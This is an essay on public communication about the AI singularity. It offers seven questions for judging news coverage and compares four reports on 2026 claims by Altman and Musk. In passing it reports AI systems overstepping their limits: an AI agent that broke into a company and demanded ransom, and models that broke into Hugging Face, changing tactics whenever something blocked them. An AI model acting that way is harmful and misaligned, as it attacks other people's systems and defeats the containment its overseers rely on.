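People who take advanced AI seriously have long disagreed about whether the public should hear about the singularity. Supporters of publicity argue mostly on democratic grounds that voters can't prepare for something they have never heard of, or elect anyone to deal with it. They also argue that a strange, vivid word spreads further than a careful one. Opponents reply that the word sounds like science fiction, so people either laugh at it or react to it in the wrong way. We can now check some of the predictions both sides made.

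### Should the public hear about it?

In 2008 the main professional association for AI research, the AAAI, asked a panel of leading researchers to consider the long-term effects of their work. Horvitz and Selman reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009) that the panel doubted there would be an intelligence explosion or a "coming singularity". The panel noticed that non-experts felt an urgency the researchers didn't share, and that a film of Kurzweil's book was on its way. It suggested telling people how unlikely the radical outcomes were and directing public attention to nearer-term problems.

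This reassurance was soon outdated. In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, Selman recalled that the panel had found the warnings too alarmist and perhaps "over-hyped". A good fraction of AI researchers had since changed their minds, mainly because machines were starting to be able to see. The panel may still prove right about the intelligence explosion. But playing down an idea also influences the public, and experts can misjudge an idea as badly as enthusiasts can.

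The panel did better on nearer-term problems, warning that malicious software might one day learn and reason. According to Shivam, a security firm in 2026 described an AI agent that broke into a company, fixed its own failed login within 31 seconds, encrypted more than 1,300 records and demanded a ransom.

Supporters of the Singularity Institute had the opposite worry, that nobody would take them seriously. When NPR broadcast an item on the singularity in January 2011, arundelo (2011) posted the link on LessWrong in *NPR show All Things Considered on the Singularity and SIAI*, and commenters argued about who such coverage was for. One had cringed when Yudkowsky mentioned an "intergalactic civilization" on air. Another thought such language would put off academics but attract everyone else, because almost nobody would care about an academic treatment. A third wanted to discuss mass unemployment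 first and let people work up to the stranger risks.

The prediction about academics was largely right, since researchers' discomfort was one reason the institute later changed its name. But the public did care about an academic treatment. Three years after the broadcast, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* became a bestseller without relying on the word "singularity".

A writer at the website Futurismic (2011) was gloomier about transhumanism, predicting that once the movement became visible, people would demonise it, the media would misrepresent it and companies would adopt it for their own branding. For the singularity, the prediction about companies has held up best, since by 2026 the people who used the word most prominently ran AI companies.

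Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worried that publicity could start a race to build powerful AI. In *Spreading messages to help with the most important century* (2023), he imagined trying to persuade a friend that AI could soon be extremely powerful and that building it in haste could be disastrous for everyone. The friend accepted the point about power first, because it was easier to understand, and rushed off to make sure that the right country built the technology before anyone else. Karnofsky wrote that he had seen this happen in several important cases, but he didn't name them, so readers can't check his claim.

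Other evidence for Karnofsky's worry is mixed. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll, the people most likely to expect superhuman AI were also the most supportive of regulation. But Karnofsky was especially worried about governments, and Trump's "Super Intelligence" order is more consistent with that worry. Trump adopted the grandest name for AI while opposing any slowdown, though he might have opposed one anyway. Karnofsky still favoured spreading the message, as long as people explained how and why AI could go wrong.

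Talk of a singularity can also hide the people who make the decisions. In *Sam Altman says we’re ‘in the singularity’ with AI*, Riemer and Peter (2026) object to calling OpenAI's models a "rogue" agent after the models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. They argue that this blames the technology and excuses the engineers who failed to contain it. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* draws a comparison with the Y2K scare, when people feared that computers would fail in 2000 because of how they stored dates. Predictions of an apocalypse made the fault seem beyond human control, although engineers knew the cause and could repair it. The comparison fits the break-in, which better security might have prevented, but it fits AI that outthinks its makers less well, because nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe.

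### Seven questions for a reader

Most people will learn about the singularity from news reports, and they can judge much of a report's quality without knowing computer science.

1. Does the writer define the word? Without a definition, readers can't tell what would count as evidence, and the speaker can change the meaning later. The term "AGI" has had this problem. Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI, and by August, according to Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, he was saying that the term wasn't useful. A shared definition makes a disagreement easier to resolve. van Rooyen (2026), in *SA experts split on whether the singularity has begun*, found two South African experts who agreed on the test for a singularity and differed only on the verdict.

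2. Does the writer separate the mechanism from the outcome? The share of a company's code that AI writes is evidence about self-improvement. It tells us very little about whether people can still foresee the future.

3. Does the writer separate what people have measured from what they forecast? Shivam reports that Anthropic took 444 days to get from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4, then 186 days to its next leading model, then 73. Each gap is about 0.4 times the one before. If that pattern had continued, the remaining gaps would have added up to only about seven weeks, and Anthropic would have released infinitely many models by the end of them. Instead, the gap levelled off at around 60 days. The three gaps were real measurements, but the pattern was a poor forecast.

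4. Would anything prove the claim wrong? As Quiroz-Gutierrez points out, if the singularity is gradual, as Altman describes it, people can treat each new ability as another sign that it has arrived. They also need to say what its absence would look like. A date helps, but a distant one costs the forecaster little. Bostrom calls two decades a "sweet spot", since it is close enough to attract attention and may be about as long as the forecaster's remaining career.

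5. Does the writer state the speaker's interest and past record? Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, complains that technology reporters often repeat executives' predictions without checking either. In August 2026, for example, Musk expected AI to do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus treats this as Musk's failed forecast for 2025 with a later date, which isn't quite fair, because the new one leaves out physical work. But readers should still know about the old one.

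6. Does the writer show the spread of expert opinion? In September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a greater than 10 percent chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable". The presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." The writer of Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* uses this exchange to argue that journalists are too ready to trust people who build AI and too quick to label everyone else a sceptic. Quoting one believer and one sceptic isn't enough either, since it suggests an even split whatever the true numbers are.

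7. Does the writer give the audience anything to act on? Readers who learn only that a vast change is coming can't do much with the news. The Week quotes the technology executive Robert Szczerba, who wrote that business owners should know what their AI systems can do today without supervision, and what evidence would show autonomy growing faster than their controls. That is useful advice whether or not a singularity has begun.

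### Four reports on the July claims

The table applies these questions to four reports on the claims Altman and Musk made in July 2026. Shivam's report appeared in the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*.

| Question | ABC News | Axios | Live Science | Shivam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | AI that can improve itself | Machines that start to speed up their own evolution | A point past which people can't predict or control technology | A history of the word, with some mistakes |
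| Mechanism and outcome | Merged | Partly separate | Partly separate | Separate |
| Measurement and forecast | Almost no measurements | Partly separate | Partly separate | Mostly separate |
| What would refute the claim | Nothing | Nothing definite | Tests of intelligence, which don't match the definition | A check on whether AI improves its successor unaided |
| Speaker's interest | Not stated | Not stated | Stated by a critic | Not stated |
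| Spread of opinion | No independent experts | Industry figures only | Several sceptics | Five outside experts, one of whom agrees with Altman |
| Something to act on | Government checks on new models | Very little | Better containment of models during tests | A request for ways to slow AI |

The weakest part of ABC News' 27 July report is its opening sentence, which says Altman claimed that AI has reached a threshold where it can improve itself. In the remarks the report quotes, he says only that "we're now, like, in the singularity". The reporter seems to have supplied a definition of the singularity and then attributed the resulting claim to Altman. A reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had announced a technical breakthrough.

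The report quotes only one other AI executive, Dario Amodei, from an interview the month before. He wasn't responding to Altman, but he proposed that the government should be able to block unsafe AI. The report also mentions a June executive order that asks companies to share models with the government before a wider release. These details give voters specific policies to support or oppose, which many reports on the singularity don't.

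Axios's 6 August definition could mean the first time AI helped a researcher or the first time it worked alone. Axios was clearer in later passages, explaining that people still chose the goals and checked the results, and distinguishing an intelligence explosion inside the laboratories from a change in daily life.

The article's last line goes too far, though, in describing the people building advanced AI as increasingly convinced that the singularity's event horizon is behind them. That fits Altman and Musk, but Axios also quotes Demis Hassabis, who put humanity only in the "foothills".

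The best question is in a Live Science headline, which asks how anyone would know that a singularity had happened. The article defines the singularity by unpredictability but answers the question with tests of intelligence, which don't fit that definition. One of these tests is ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles on which the best model scored 30.2 percent on 24 July, while people generally score close to 100. A higher score would show that AI had become more capable, but not that people had lost the ability to predict technology or that AI was speeding up its own development.

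Live Science's sceptics offer a useful view of the security incidents. Jon Crowcroft blames poor containment, and says he and his colleagues built a system that lets Britain's health service work safely on confidential data. He dismisses the break-in at Hugging Face as tedious, amateurish automation. Shivam's account of the same event, based on Hugging Face's own investigation, is more worrying. The investigation found that the models took about 17,600 actions over several days and changed tactics whenever something blocked them. The two accounts are compatible, since simple methods can be dangerous when a machine keeps trying them. But someone who read only one of the articles would get a very different impression of the event depending on which one they read.

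Shivam did best overall. He recognised that Altman's remark was about a word rather than a new ability, and that the executives used the same vocabulary for different positions. He also warned that frequent releases don't prove large gains, because version numbers are partly a marketing decision.

Shivam's mistakes are mostly about who said what. Besides crediting Good with the "singularity", he counts Jensen Huang's remark about AGI as a version of the singularity claim. He also presents Musk as endorsing Altman, although the Musk post he reproduces is dated three days before Altman's podcast. He attributes Brian Jackson's comments to *Forbes*, but Jackson made them to *Fortune*. None of this undermines his main argument, but the errors about Huang and Musk make the executives look more united than they were.

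Only Live Science raised the question of motive, quoting Crowcroft's accusation that the companies were talking nonsense to "keep the hype afloat". None of the other three reporters mentioned that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, though they could have done so in one sentence.

Some reporters expected more evidence from Musk when he announced in November that superintelligence had undeniably arrived. El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* noted that he had named no model and offered no specific evidence, though he was replying to a post about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. Two days earlier, an Anthropic researcher had announced that he had proved it with Claude. The article also quotes the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who replied that AI still couldn't drive a car in all conditions, while most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about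 20 hours. Neither man could be shown to be wrong, because Musk was thinking of mathematics, LeCun was thinking of driving, and they had not agreed on a definition of superintelligence.

### Why reach is a poor measure

Nearly 600,000 people read Altman's essay *The Gentle Singularity*, according to Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026), but readership doesn't show what people learned. The Ars Technica writer took the essay's main point to be that AI is "all upside", although Altman had also written that the safety problems needed solving. Shivam points out that a year later people picked up Altman's loose podcast remark rather than the essay's careful distinction between a "larval" form of self-improvement and the full kind.

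Accurate talk also does not guarantee that people will understand it or act as the speaker hoped. Everything Karnofsky tells his imaginary friend may be accurate, but the friend absorbs only half of it and does the opposite of what Karnofsky wanted. Other people may understand a warning and carry on as before. When Musk posted that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", the American broadcaster Glenn Beck explained to his audience what Musk meant by the word. Blaze Media's *Elon Musk’s AI 'singularity' WARNING explained* describes it as shocking that most people seemed "totally fine" with the post. This impression is believable, though it was not based on a survey.

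Karnofsky suggests a higher standard than reach. He wants people to understand the problem well enough to hold a reasonable position in a detailed argument. Publishers count readers partly because that is much easier than checking whether an article met this standard, since someone would have to question its readers afterwards and then wait to see whether they voted, worked or invested differently.

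The seven questions have a similar weakness because they judge the writing, not its effects. A careful article may have few readers, and a crude message can start a useful debate. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic because AI companies were "gambling with our lives". The lines Prospect quotes rely mainly on what people in the industry believe and offer no way to test it. Yet his posts set off a political argument that years of careful books had not. Prospect suggests the posts may have been the final trigger after a long period of growing unease, in which case the books may have contributed to that unease.

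Attention doesn't always lead to new policy proposals, either. In November, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, posted that "Superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari responded by demanding a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, and that Bernie Sanders joined the calls for action. Sanders had already proposed both measures in September, so Wang's post gave him another occasion to argue for them.

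Strict tests can also penalise ideas at an early stage. Good's 1965 passage on the intelligence explosion contained no measurements and no way to refute it, so an editor who insisted on both would have cut it. Horvitz and Selman's report, which gave the considered view of leading experts and recommended practical work, would have done much better on the same tests. Five years after the report, many AI researchers were taking Good's idea seriously, and Selman was explaining why their views had changed.
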